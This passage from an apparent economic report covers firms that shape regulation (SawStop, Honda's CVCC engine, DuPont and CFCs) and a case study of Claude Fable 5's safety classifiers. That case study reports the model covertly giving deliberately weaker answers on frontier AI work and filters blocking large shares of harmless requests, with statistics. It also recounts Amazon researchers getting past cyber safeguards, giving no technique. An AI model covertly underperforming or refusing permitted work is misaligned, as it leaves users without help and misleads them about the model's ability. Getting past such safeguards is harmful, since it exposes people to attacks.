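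Large contractors have a clear reason to pay extra, because they lose money and working time when an employee is injured. A hobbyist may underestimate the danger or not have $900. Mohorovic thought hobbyists had made an informed choice, since everyone can see that a spinning blade is dangerous. Adler replied that people know a blade can cut them but not how likely an accident is. He also pointed out that others bear about $1 billion of the cost each year through insurance premiums and taxes.

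Adler expected competition and experience to lower prices, and wrote in 2017 that SawStop would soon sell a bench saw for around $300. Its cheapest model in 2023 cost three times that, likely in part because it lacked competitors. Another commissioner explained their absence differently in CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule* (2023). He suspected that manufacturers feared liability, because selling one safer model would help injured customers argue that the company's other saws were needlessly dangerous. He presented no direct evidence for this, and Bosch had been willing to launch a safer saw alongside its ordinary ones.

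Under a mandate, if SawStop had licensed everyone at 8%, it would have collected royalties but lost its main selling point. It could therefore have gained the monopoly its critics feared only by breaking its pledge or interpreting it narrowly.

### Where private control weakened the case

At first, the patents did little to weaken the case for a rule. In 2003 Gass and his partners had no saw on the market, so they stood to earn more if other companies used the brake widely. Their interests changed once they became manufacturers, and this began to affect the rulemaking in January 2017, with the order against Bosch. Until then, the CPSC could point to two companies with affordable saws that passed its test. When it voted three months later, only SawStop could sell one. SawStop had shown that the standard was achievable, but its rivals could now argue that only SawStop could meet it. Honda,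 by contrast, licensed its low-emission engine to other carmakers.

SawStop was entitled to enforce its patents, and the trade commission agreed that Bosch had infringed them. SawStop could instead have offered Bosch a licence on published terms, which would have given the CPSC a second supplier and an actual licence price to consider. Even a licence might not have kept a competitor in the market. The two companies eventually reached an agreement, but Bosch never resumed sales in the United States.

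Dependence on one supplier also lengthened the proposed rule's timetable. Safety rules of this kind normally take effect within 180 days, but in 2023 the CPSC proposed 36 months, mainly to give other companies time to develop their own systems or negotiate licences. The commissioner who suspected a fear of liability objected that three more years of waiting would mean another 150,000 injuries. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in April 2024 would have delayed the rule until five years after SawStop's patents expired or became open to other manufacturers, which could mean 2038 for a patent that runs to 2033.

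It is less clear that the patents caused the rule's withdrawal. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) objects to rules that reduce competition or give foreign companies an unfair advantage, which fits SawStop and its German owner. But the CPSC dropped five other proposals on the same day, including ones on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters, and its new leadership favoured deregulation. The agency's chairman was now Feldman, one of SawStop's sharpest critics. The new leadership might well have withdrawn the table saw rule even if every manufacturer had been free to use the brake.

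## Honda and DuPont: firms that could meet a strict standard before their rivals

In late 1972 a Honda engine met the American emission limits for 1975 cars, which Detroit's carmakers had said were impossible to meet in time. Regulators relaxed the limits anyway. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did not have a substitute ready when it came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It got the rule it asked for, though people still disagree about its motives.

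### The 1975 standards and Honda's engine

The Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970 required 1975 cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than 1970 models. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the limits at 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide and 0.41 for hydrocarbons, and a car had to meet them for 50,000 miles. Congress wanted to force carmakers to develop new technology, and it had reason to expect them to be slow. The Justice Department had sued the four largest in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls, and the companies settled. Judge Leventhal recalled the suit in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a case about the new limits.

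The law also let a carmaker ask the EPA for a one-year delay if it had tried in good faith to meet the standard and could show that the technology was not available.

Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons are left over when fuel burns incompletely, so a hotter, more thorough burn reduces them. But high temperatures also produce nitrogen oxides, a third pollutant that the law limited. Most carmakers planned to clean the exhaust with a catalytic converter, while Honda changed the way the fuel burned.

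A lean mixture, with a lot of air for each unit of fuel, burns cooler and more completely, but a spark has trouble lighting it. *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980) explains that Honda therefore added a small chamber around each spark plug. The engine fed this chamber a rich mixture of about four parts air to one part fuel, and the main cylinder a lean one of about 20 to one. The spark lit the rich mixture, which made up 5% of the total, and the flame from it lit the rest. The slow burn in the main cylinder stayed cool enough to limit nitrogen oxides and lasted long enough to use up most of the fuel.

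According to Honda's own history, the company set up a ten-person air pollution research group in 1965, five years before Congress acted. By 1970, about 560 people, or 70% of its research staff, were working on some part of the engine. Honda had entered the car market late and sold three main models in Japan, compared with Toyota's eight, so it needed something its larger competitors lacked.

The EPA tested Honda's prototypes in late 1972. Even at high mileage, they emitted 37% less hydrocarbon and 24% less carbon monoxide than the 1975 limits allowed. The company told the EPA that it no longer wanted a delay, according to Time's *Honda Comes Clean*.

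Detroit's engineers replied that the engine worked only in small cars, burned 25% more fuel and lost 25% of its power. Ford doubted that anyone could adapt it to a big V-8. Honda then fitted its cylinder heads to a V-8 Chevrolet Impala, and the car met the 1975 limits while using slightly less fuel than before. An EPA official did find that Honda's prototype used 20% more fuel than other cars of its weight, although it was also more powerful. But from 1974 to 1977, the CVCC version of Honda's small Civic had the best mileage of the roughly 300 models the EPA rated.

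### What the court decided

Honda's proof came too late for the first dispute over delaying the limits. Volvo, Ford, General Motors (GM), Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester had applied for the delay in spring 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused them all in May. The four American companies challenged the refusal in court. Japanese Nostalgic Car's *50 Year Club*, an enthusiast's account, dates Honda's pass to 14 December, four days before the judges heard the case. The judges' opinion does not mention Honda. They reviewed a record that the EPA had assembled mainly from hearings in April, when no car had met the limits over 50,000 miles.

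Ruckelshaus had therefore relied on a prediction. His staff took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles and multiplied them by a "deterioration factor" to estimate emissions at 50,000 miles. For Ford's cars they used factors of about 0.8, which meant the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked for an independent study, had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles would pass easily with the first factor (0.24 grams) and fail badly with the second (0.75 grams). For GM, the EPA combined the emissions of cars without converters with the performance of converters tested mostly on Fords.

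In February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA. Leventhal held that the companies had shown, with tests on real cars, that the technology was not available, and that the EPA could outweigh those tests only by showing that its prediction was reliable. He also reasoned that mistakenly refusing a delay could disrupt an industry on which about one American job in seven depended, while granting a needless one would do little harm to the air, because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than older ones.

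The court also worried about the company that was ahead. An EPA official had suggested that the agency could refuse the delay and relax the limits later if they proved too strict. But carmakers needed about two years to prepare their factories. If Ford got ready and GM did not, the EPA would probably lower the standard to GM's level at the last minute, leaving Ford with cars that cost more and drove worse. Ford would then be in the position of Firm A in the earlier two-firm example, paying for a safety feature alone after preparing for a rule meant to bind both firms. A leader may therefore prefer an early delay to a strict rule that regulators are likely to abandon.

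Honda faced less of this risk. Its engine used little fuel and needed no converter, so it could sell well whatever the limits were.

The Clean Air Act also addressed patents that stood in the way of compliance, a problem the table saw regulator could not solve. The government could ask a court to order a licence on reasonable terms if a carmaker needed someone else's patent to comply and had no reasonable alternative, and if competition would otherwise suffer. The EPA had not used this power. Leventhal doubted that it would help close to the deadline, when each company would already be committed to its own system.

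### The delay that followed

On 11 April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay and set weaker interim limits, with stricter ones for California. His decision appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973).

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
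| National limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28.0 | 3.1 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Interim national limits for 1975 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| Interim California limits for 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Honda's prototypes at high mileage | 0.26 | 2.57 | 0.98 |

Ruckelshaus accepted that engines like Honda's could meet the original limits. But the court had said that the technology must also satisfy "basic demand" for new cars. There had to be enough cars, though buyers might have to accept fewer models and the "driving preferences of hot rodders" did not count. The EPA expected Americans to buy at least ten million cars in 1975, while Honda had sold about 300,000 worldwide in 1972. Other companies could not retool for a new engine in time, so Honda's success did not show that the industry could meet the limits.

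Honda was also no longer the only company to have shown that the limits could be met. Three of GM's test cars had now met them after 50,000 miles, and the EPA estimated that companies could certify models making up at least 66% of the industry's sales. The figure was 93% for GM, 55% for Ford and zero for Chrysler. The deciding issue was production. Nobody had ever mass-produced automotive catalysts on this scale, and Ruckelshaus feared that a shortage or a faulty batch would shut down assembly lines. He gave weight to warnings from companies that supplied parts for catalysts, because those companies would lose sales if there were a delay.

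He chose to try converters in California first, partly because of how a national compromise would have affected competition. A single limit of intermediate strictness might have forced the companies furthest behind to put converters on most of their cars while the leaders used hardly any. The California rule made every company put them on about a tenth of the cars it sold. This was a sensible way to spread experience and cost, but the EPA had deliberately avoided a rule that would reward the companies that were ahead.

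The original limits slipped again after that. Congress eventually moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981.

### What Honda gained

Honda's American sales rose from about 20,500 cars in 1972 to 102,000 in 1975 and 224,000 in 1977. Honda introduced the CVCC engine to American buyers in its 1975 models, and that year it sold about 52,000 cars with the engine and 50,000 with its ordinary one. Sales of the ordinary Civic had grown by fewer than 9,000 since 1974, so most of the increase from 1974 to 1975 came from cars with the new engine.

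Buyers may have chosen these cars for reasons other than clean air. Fuel prices had jumped after the 1973 oil crisis, and the Civic had excellent mileage and the lowest sticker price in the United States, $2,729. The growth of the ordinary model suggests that some of these buyers just wanted a cheap small car. Still, the engine let Honda meet the limits without the higher fuel consumption that people then expected from emission controls. California, where the limits were strictest, was Honda's best American market.

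Stricter limits would probably have raised Honda's prices more than its sales, because it could not make many more cars. In 1973 GM's president said his company had been interested in ordering 400,000 CVCC engines for its 1975 cars. According to Abernathy and Ronan, Honda replied that it had neither the interest nor the capacity. It was struggling to meet demand in Japan, and the Japanese government's credit restrictions limited the size of its new factories.

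Honda could also profit by licensing the engine. Toyota and Ford bought broad rights to develop, build and sell it, and Chrysler and Isuzu bought more limited access. Ford reportedly agreed to pay substantial royalties on top of a fee, but it had no immediate plans to produce the engine.

The cost of the next-best method limited what Honda could charge. The Academy estimated that a CVCC V-8 would cost about $60 more to build than an ordinary one, while the EPA expected emission controls with a converter to add about $160 to the cost of a 1973 car. These estimates aren't fully comparable, but if the $100 difference were the saving per car, Ford would still have had to recover the cost of converting its factories. It put that cost at $160 million for a single line of V-8 engines, so it would have had to build 1.6 million of them to break even. Detroit's carmakers had also already spent heavily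 on converters. Once converters worked, Honda had little leverage over companies that could comply without its engine.

### Innovating to get a stricter rule

A firm deciding whether to develop a new technology has to consider how regulators will respond as well as what customers will pay. Puller (2006) modelled this choice in *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Regulatory Standards*. If regulators tighten a standard whenever someone shows that a stricter one can be met, a firm has a reason not to innovate, because its invention may only create a new obligation for itself. But when firms compete, one of them may innovate to bring about the stricter standard, because the standard will cost its rivals more.

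In the earlier example of raising rivals' costs, A's cheaper safety method lets it earn $400 more under a mandate than without one. If demonstrating the method raises the mandate's chance of passing from zero to 50%, the demonstration is worth $200 to A. But if B can copy the method for free, both firms' costs rise by 20 cents, competition limits the price increase to about that much, and A gains nothing from the mandate.

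An inventor profits most from a strict rule if rivals can't copy its technology, but a regulator can defend the rule more easily if rivals can. SawStop kept its technology to itself and never got the mandate it wanted. Honda shared its engine, which made the original limits easier to defend but reduced Honda's potential gain from them.

Established firms can also avoid the temptation by agreeing that none of them will innovate first. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the American carmakers, accusing them of something close to this. Such an agreement works only if it includes every firm that might succeed in innovating, and Honda was an outsider with few sales to protect.

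There is little sign that Honda built the engine to get a stricter law. It started the research before the standards existed and sold licences to the companies that a strict law would have hurt. Puller's mechanism is better at explaining why a firm with a finished technology would stop asking for a delay, as Honda did.

### DuPont's change of position

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-flammable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont made about half of the American supply and a quarter of the world's. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, so it could give them up more easily than a specialist producer could.

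DuPont promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were dangerous, but for years it said the evidence was insufficient. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. When the EPA considered wider limits in 1980, DuPont and other producers and users formed a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose them. DuPont also cut back its research on substitutes around then, because a more expensive gas would have no market if CFCs remained legal.

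In September 1986 DuPont changed its position and called for international limits on CFCs. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988, three US senators asked DuPont to honour its old promise and stop production, but it still refused. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

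### Profit, science or fear of a national rule

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that regulation suited DuPont commercially. CFCs had become a commodity that many companies could make. Substitutes would require expensive research and new factories, which favoured large chemical companies, and would sell only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. This is a form of raising rivals' costs in which the regulation also creates the market for the new product.

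A limit on CFCs could be profitable for existing producers even without substitutes to sell. When governments restrict supply and no new firms can enter the market, the price rises and existing producers earn more on each unit they sell. From 1990 the American government taxed the chemicals, partly to capture this windfall.

But DuPont had cut its research on substitutes years earlier and expanded it again only in 1986. That timing doesn't fit well with the popular story that the company had a substitute ready and then lobbied to ban the old product. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Parson, 2003) argues that many uses had no good substitutes when governments signed the protocol, and that the limits themselves prompted the effort to develop them. DuPont's British competitor ICI also moved quickly and was producing the main new refrigerant on a commercial scale at about the same time, so DuPont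 had no secure lead, though it may have expected to do well in substitutes.

DuPont's refusal in early March 1988 is even harder to explain by profit alone. A company that mainly wanted to force its customers onto new products should have welcomed a complete phase-out, but DuPont resisted one until the scientists reported. The new findings are therefore the best explanation for the 1988 decision.

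The scientific evidence only partly explains why DuPont called for an international limit on CFCs in 1986. Researchers had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 but had not yet established that CFCs caused it. In *Ozone Diplomacy*, Benedick (1991), the chief American negotiator, emphasises the threat of national regulation. An environmental group had sued the EPA to make it regulate CFCs, and American producers feared that the United States would act alone. They had already lost most of the domestic spray can market in 1978, while European competitors went on selling CFCs for that use. If further limits were coming, DuPont was better off with limits that also applied to its British competitor ICI. Some Europeans suspected the Americans of using the ozone problem to sell secret substitutes, which Benedick denies. He had an interest in defending the American position, but his explanation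 fits DuPont's request for an international limit rather than a national one.

Fear of liability may have contributed to DuPont's decision. People with skin cancer might have sued, and the company's own promise would have been awkward to explain in court. This motive seems to have less direct evidence than the others, and DuPont could have been sued over past sales whatever it did next.

A firm can also have both motives at once. A company that expects regulation anyway has good reason to ask for a version that covers its competitors, and a reasonable chance in the substitute market makes that version easier to accept. Support for a rule doesn't by itself show which motive a firm has, whether the firm is a chemical company in 1986 or an AI company today. We learn more from how a firm responds when offered an even stricter rule, as we do from DuPont's answer to the senators.

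### Why the rule had to be international

If the United States had limited CFCs alone, foreign producers would have been in the same position as the third firm in the two-firm example, which the requirement did not cover. They could have supplied the rest of the world and, unless Congress also restricted imports, sold CFCs or products containing them to Americans. DuPont would have lost sales, and much of the damage to the ozone layer would have continued, because CFCs spread around the world wherever people release them.

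The Montreal Protocol dealt with this in two ways. It could take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC use, had ratified it, so no country had to comply while most of the market stayed outside. It also required members to ban imports of CFCs from countries that did not join, and later banned exports to them. A producer could not escape the limits by moving to a non-member and selling back to its old customers, and a country that stayed out risked losing its supply.

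The treaty's limits still didn't apply equally to every country at first. Developing countries with low CFC use got ten extra years to comply, because they had done little to cause the problem and could least afford the substitutes. The extension made it easier for them to join, but it also let some factories keep making CFCs legally after those in rich countries had to stop. In the 1990s, smugglers brought cheap CFCs into the United States and Europe, where owners of old air conditioners still wanted them. Customs officers then had to stop the smuggling to protect the market for substitutes that the treaty had created.

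## Claude Fable 5: safety filters as a cost to users and a condition of sale

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new AI model under two names. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, had filters that blocked many requests about hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a few organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, after a warning from Amazon, the US government restricted both versions and Anthropic took them off the market. The government considered the filters too weak, although customers had complained that they blocked too much.

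### How the filters work

The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests to the main model and its answers. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. When a classifier blocked a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Businesses using Fable 5 through its programming interface got a refusal unless they had set up this fallback themselves.

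Harmless hacking questions are hard to tell from dangerous ones because a consultant testing a bank's defences may send the same request as a thief. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore added a "safety margin", setting the classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Claude model.

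A safety margin can block many harmless requests for each extra dangerous one it stops. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous. A narrow classifier stops 90 of them and also blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests, or about 5,000. A broad one stops 99 but blocks 5% of the harmless requests, or about 50,000. The broad classifier therefore blocks about 5,000 more harmless requests for each extra dangerous one it stops.

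In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic divides requests into four groups. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk ones, which include most of the work of penetration testers, whom clients pay to simulate attacks. They allow many low-risk requests but block a large fraction of them. They aren't meant to block ordinary work such as debugging, though they sometimes do.

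In biology, the safety margin covered nearly the whole subject. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, so Anthropic accepted a worse product for biologists in exchange for an earlier launch. The launch was still delayed somewhat. Nathan Lambert, who researches open AI models, estimated in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the public got the model more than two months after Anthropic had finished training it. In the month before launch, Anthropic also moved staff from other teams to double the number working on cyber safeguards.

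### How much users lost

Estimates of how often the classifiers intervened range from under 5% to nearly 100%. The first figure below comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, which Lambert quotes. The others appear in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

| Who measured | What they counted | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | User sessions with at least one fallback | Under 5% |
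| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. Science questions caused most of the fallbacks in Artificial Analysis's index, and many of Anthropic's customers rarely ask them.

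The chance of triggering a classifier also rises with the length of a task. If each request has a 1% chance of triggering one, independently of the others, a task with *n* requests has a 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> chance of doing so at least once, which is 1% for one request and 35% for 43. Anthropic's figure counts a quick chat and a day-long project as one session each, so it may be a poor measure of how often the heaviest users trigger a classifier.

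The scoring method can matter even more. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions, the score was 93.18%, the second highest of any model. With every refusal counted as a failure, it was 55.56%, which put Fable 5 in 94th place. The 37.6-point gap is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. If Opus 4.8 answered about 93% of the blocked questions correctly, Fable 5 refused about 40% of the test.

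On the Vals Index, the company's overall score for economically useful work, the same change in scoring made almost no difference (75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it) because few of those tasks trigger a classifier. An accountant could use Fable 5 for weeks without noticing the filters. A chemist with the fallback turned on would get good answers, but many would come from Opus 4.8, which was already on sale at half the price.

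GPQA Diamond understates the loss because Opus 4.8 does so well on it. The gap between the two models is larger on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty, so this isn't a clean measure of how much performance is lost to the fallback.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next versions in September 2026, provides a better comparison. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are again one model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with Opus 4.8 completing the tasks that the cyber classifiers blocked. The filters therefore lowered the score by about five points, or 8%. Anthropic ran this test itself, and the result reflects improvements it had made to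 the classifiers since June.

The classifiers also use computing power, but the amount they need has fallen sharply. Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", which it described in early 2025, added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model. A redesigned version in January 2026 added about 1%. Both figures are for earlier models and a narrower set of dangerous topics, so Fable 5's classifiers may use more. If the figure is near 1%, though, blocked customers account for much more of the safety tax than computing does.

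### Whether customers left

In June 2026 no competitor offered the public an unfiltered model as capable as Fable 5. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a user who gets Opus 4.8 is no worse off than if Anthropic had never released Fable 5. A customer who compared the alternatives calmly would have had little reason to leave Anthropic.

Many users were less calm about it. People reported losing access to Fable 5 over a question about the loyalty of government employees, a pure mathematics question, and a paper on the ethics of spreading life through space that mentioned bacterial spores. A user in biotechnology asked whether Claude would answer any of his questions, and he lost access for that question too. He blamed Claude's stored memory of his earlier work. People chose to post these complaints, so they show how odd the mistakes could be but not how common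 they were.

The only evidence of customers switching is also anecdotal. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a research firm, wrote that OpenAI's share of usage had grown relative to Anthropic's despite the launch. Several heavy users at his firm had run into senseless refusals, tried OpenAI's coding tool Codex out of annoyance and ended up preferring it to Opus 4.8. He was describing a single day, and he didn't make clear whose usage he had counted. But his story shows how a false positive can harm a company beyond the blocked request, by leading a customer to try a rival's product that habit had kept them from trying.

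But another user deleted thousands of lines mentioning biology from a project so that Fable 5 would work on it, which suggests that this user saw no close substitute for the model.

Longer-term data would be hard to interpret because the suspension began only three days after launch. Users who moved to OpenAI in the second half of June may have done so only because Fable 5 was unavailable. A cleaner test would compare biologists with a group such as accountants after July, when both could use Fable 5 again but only the biologists often triggered the filters.

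The suspension also gave foreign customers a reason to leave that was unrelated to false positives. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that politicians in France and Britain cited the suspension as proof that their countries depended too heavily on American AI. A British hospital may prefer a slightly weaker model to one that the US government can shut off overnight.

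### The hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic built one safeguard into Fable 5 that gave users deliberately weaker answers without telling them. It applied to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. The company disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, which describes its abilities and risks. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026).

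Those organisations were likely to include Anthropic's rivals. By June 2026, a model as good at programming as Fable 5 was valuable for building other AI models, so withholding its help could raise rivals' costs. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use talk of safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Goldman (2026) collects these and other criticisms in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

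Anthropic said it set the limit because it might otherwise speed up developers whose systems would be just as dangerous and possibly less well protected. This worry is coherent, but the limit described in the system card depended on the task, so a careful rival would have got the same weakened help as a careless one. However, Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the company was partly enforcing a restriction it had announced long before. The evidence is consistent with a safety motive, a competitive motive, or both.

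The secrecy also made Fable 5 less useful even to researchers whose answers it never weakened, because a researcher who got a poor answer could no longer tell whether the model had failed or had been restricted. Lambert wrote that he could not trust the model in his own field.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. It apologised, promised to make these safeguards visible and warned that users might see more false positives as a result. Lambert welcomed the change but thought some of the damage to trust remained. The change ended the deception, but rivals still couldn't get Fable 5's full help with this kind of work. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, has similar classifiers for a small set of tasks, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

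### From launch to suspension and back

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of the planned launch several times and that officials did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and obtained restricted information about cyberattacks. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

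Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 5:30 p.m. the company received a letter imposing export controls, which required it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off access for everyone.

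Over the next two and a half weeks the company worked with the government and Amazon on the problem. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

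The parties disagree about how serious the flaw was and how Anthropic reacted. Anthropic says the technique produced only routine defensive work, that weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws, and that the request fell within the safety margin. A source at the company said officials gave it 90 minutes to remove the models and did not provide details of the threat. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking described the company as "overly confident".

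Both accounts could be largely true. Officials may have asked for a withdrawal without giving details, and Amodei may have refused because he thought the flaw was minor. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, sided with Anthropic on the technical question. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so it had chosen its reviewer, but her view is the closest thing to a public outside assessment.

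Amazon has said little beyond that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. It stood to lose money from the suspension because it was a major investor in Anthropic and was selling Fable 5 through its own cloud service, as AWS (2026) had announced, so a simple attempt to sabotage a competitor doesn't explain its actions well. The five other companies remain unnamed, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them stood to gain.

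The government has not published the order, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it probably rests on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The department had often used this power to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never to bar every foreigner from a product. Some observers suspected retaliation because the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but Sacks denied a connection.

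In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was the body that made such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate, although they may have formed that view after the order.

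### Who had leverage over whom

The government was able to stop Anthropic from selling its best product within hours. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't share new models with the government before release, although an executive order of 2 June had made that sharing voluntary. One person familiar with the events described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

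When the suspension ended, Anthropic promised to give government testers wider early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, provide computing power for their research and report serious safeguard failures quickly. Not all of this was new, because Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. But it was in a poor position to bargain over the new commitments while its main product was off the market.

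The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 four days before it allowed the public to use Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had weaker filters. This suggests that officials wanted defenders of American networks to have the model, which would have given Anthropic some leverage. But a short list of organisations was also easier to check than millions of users, so the order of events is only weak evidence that Anthropic had any.

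The restriction applied to a single company. An administration official told Axios that other models were less dangerous than Mythos and that any future model as dangerous would have to go through the government first. If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could produce the same results, the suspension took a product off the market but left the ability that had caused the alarm available elsewhere. Officials may instead have worried that someone who could get past the filters in one place might get past them somewhere more dangerous. The main technical disagreement is over whether a narrow failure is evidence of a wider one, and neither side has published enough to settle it.

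The suspension made a wide safety margin more valuable. Suppose a wider margin annoys enough customers to cost a company 1% of a product's yearly revenue. An 18-day suspension costs about 5%, so the wider margin pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a suspension by more than 20 percentage points. This estimate leaves out customers who never come back and the attacks the filters are meant to prevent. As thezvi observes, Anthropic's broad filters look less unreasonable now that a single miss has led to a takedown.

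This kind of pressure also tends to make a company block more than its customers would like, and possibly more than is good for security. Officials hear about dangerous requests that get through, but they aren't affected when a programmer can't debug a website. Moussouris warned that defenders can't keep up with attackers unless AI models help them with this sort of work.

If the government keeps checking the most capable models before release, strong classifiers will become a safety capability in this report's sense, because a company that has them can sell earlier than one that has to develop them first. Anthropic's rivals, though, learned what the government might demand without losing 18 days of sales. In the model by Choi and colleagues, firms sometimes wait for this reason, since a rival that releases first reveals whether the product is safe.

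### A scale for safeguard failures

The AI industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass was, and Anthropic blamed part of the confusion in June on this. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft one. The draft rates failures of cyber safeguards from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. It scores a technique on four questions:

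- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the answer to the first question is "no further at all", the scoring stops and the failure gets a 0.

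According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique gave an attacker nothing that weaker models couldn't provide. If so, the draft scale would probably have rated the technique at or near 0, and a government following the scale would have had little reason to act. Anthropic was helping to write the scale within weeks of losing a dispute about it.

It is still reasonable for the scale to score a trick by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. Tricking a model into finding the flaw that month would have given an attacker a powerful new means of attack. Every security scanner now detects it, so the same trick would score 0.

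That example also shows one way the scale works against Anthropic. The first company to reach a new level of ability faces the harshest ratings, because no other model on the market can do what its model does. When a second company reaches that level, the same failure may add less to what attackers already have and so get a lower score. A company that expected to stay ahead would not choose this rule purely for its own benefit. Amazon's part in the drafting also gives some protection against a self-serving scale, since Amazon's report started the dispute.

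Anthropic published the scale as an early draft and asked for criticism. The scale gives Anthropic real influence only if officials use it to decide when to intervene. Anthropic wanted the eventual rules to become law and apply equally to every developer of advanced models, which would keep it from being the only company restricted.

### Fewer false positives by autumn

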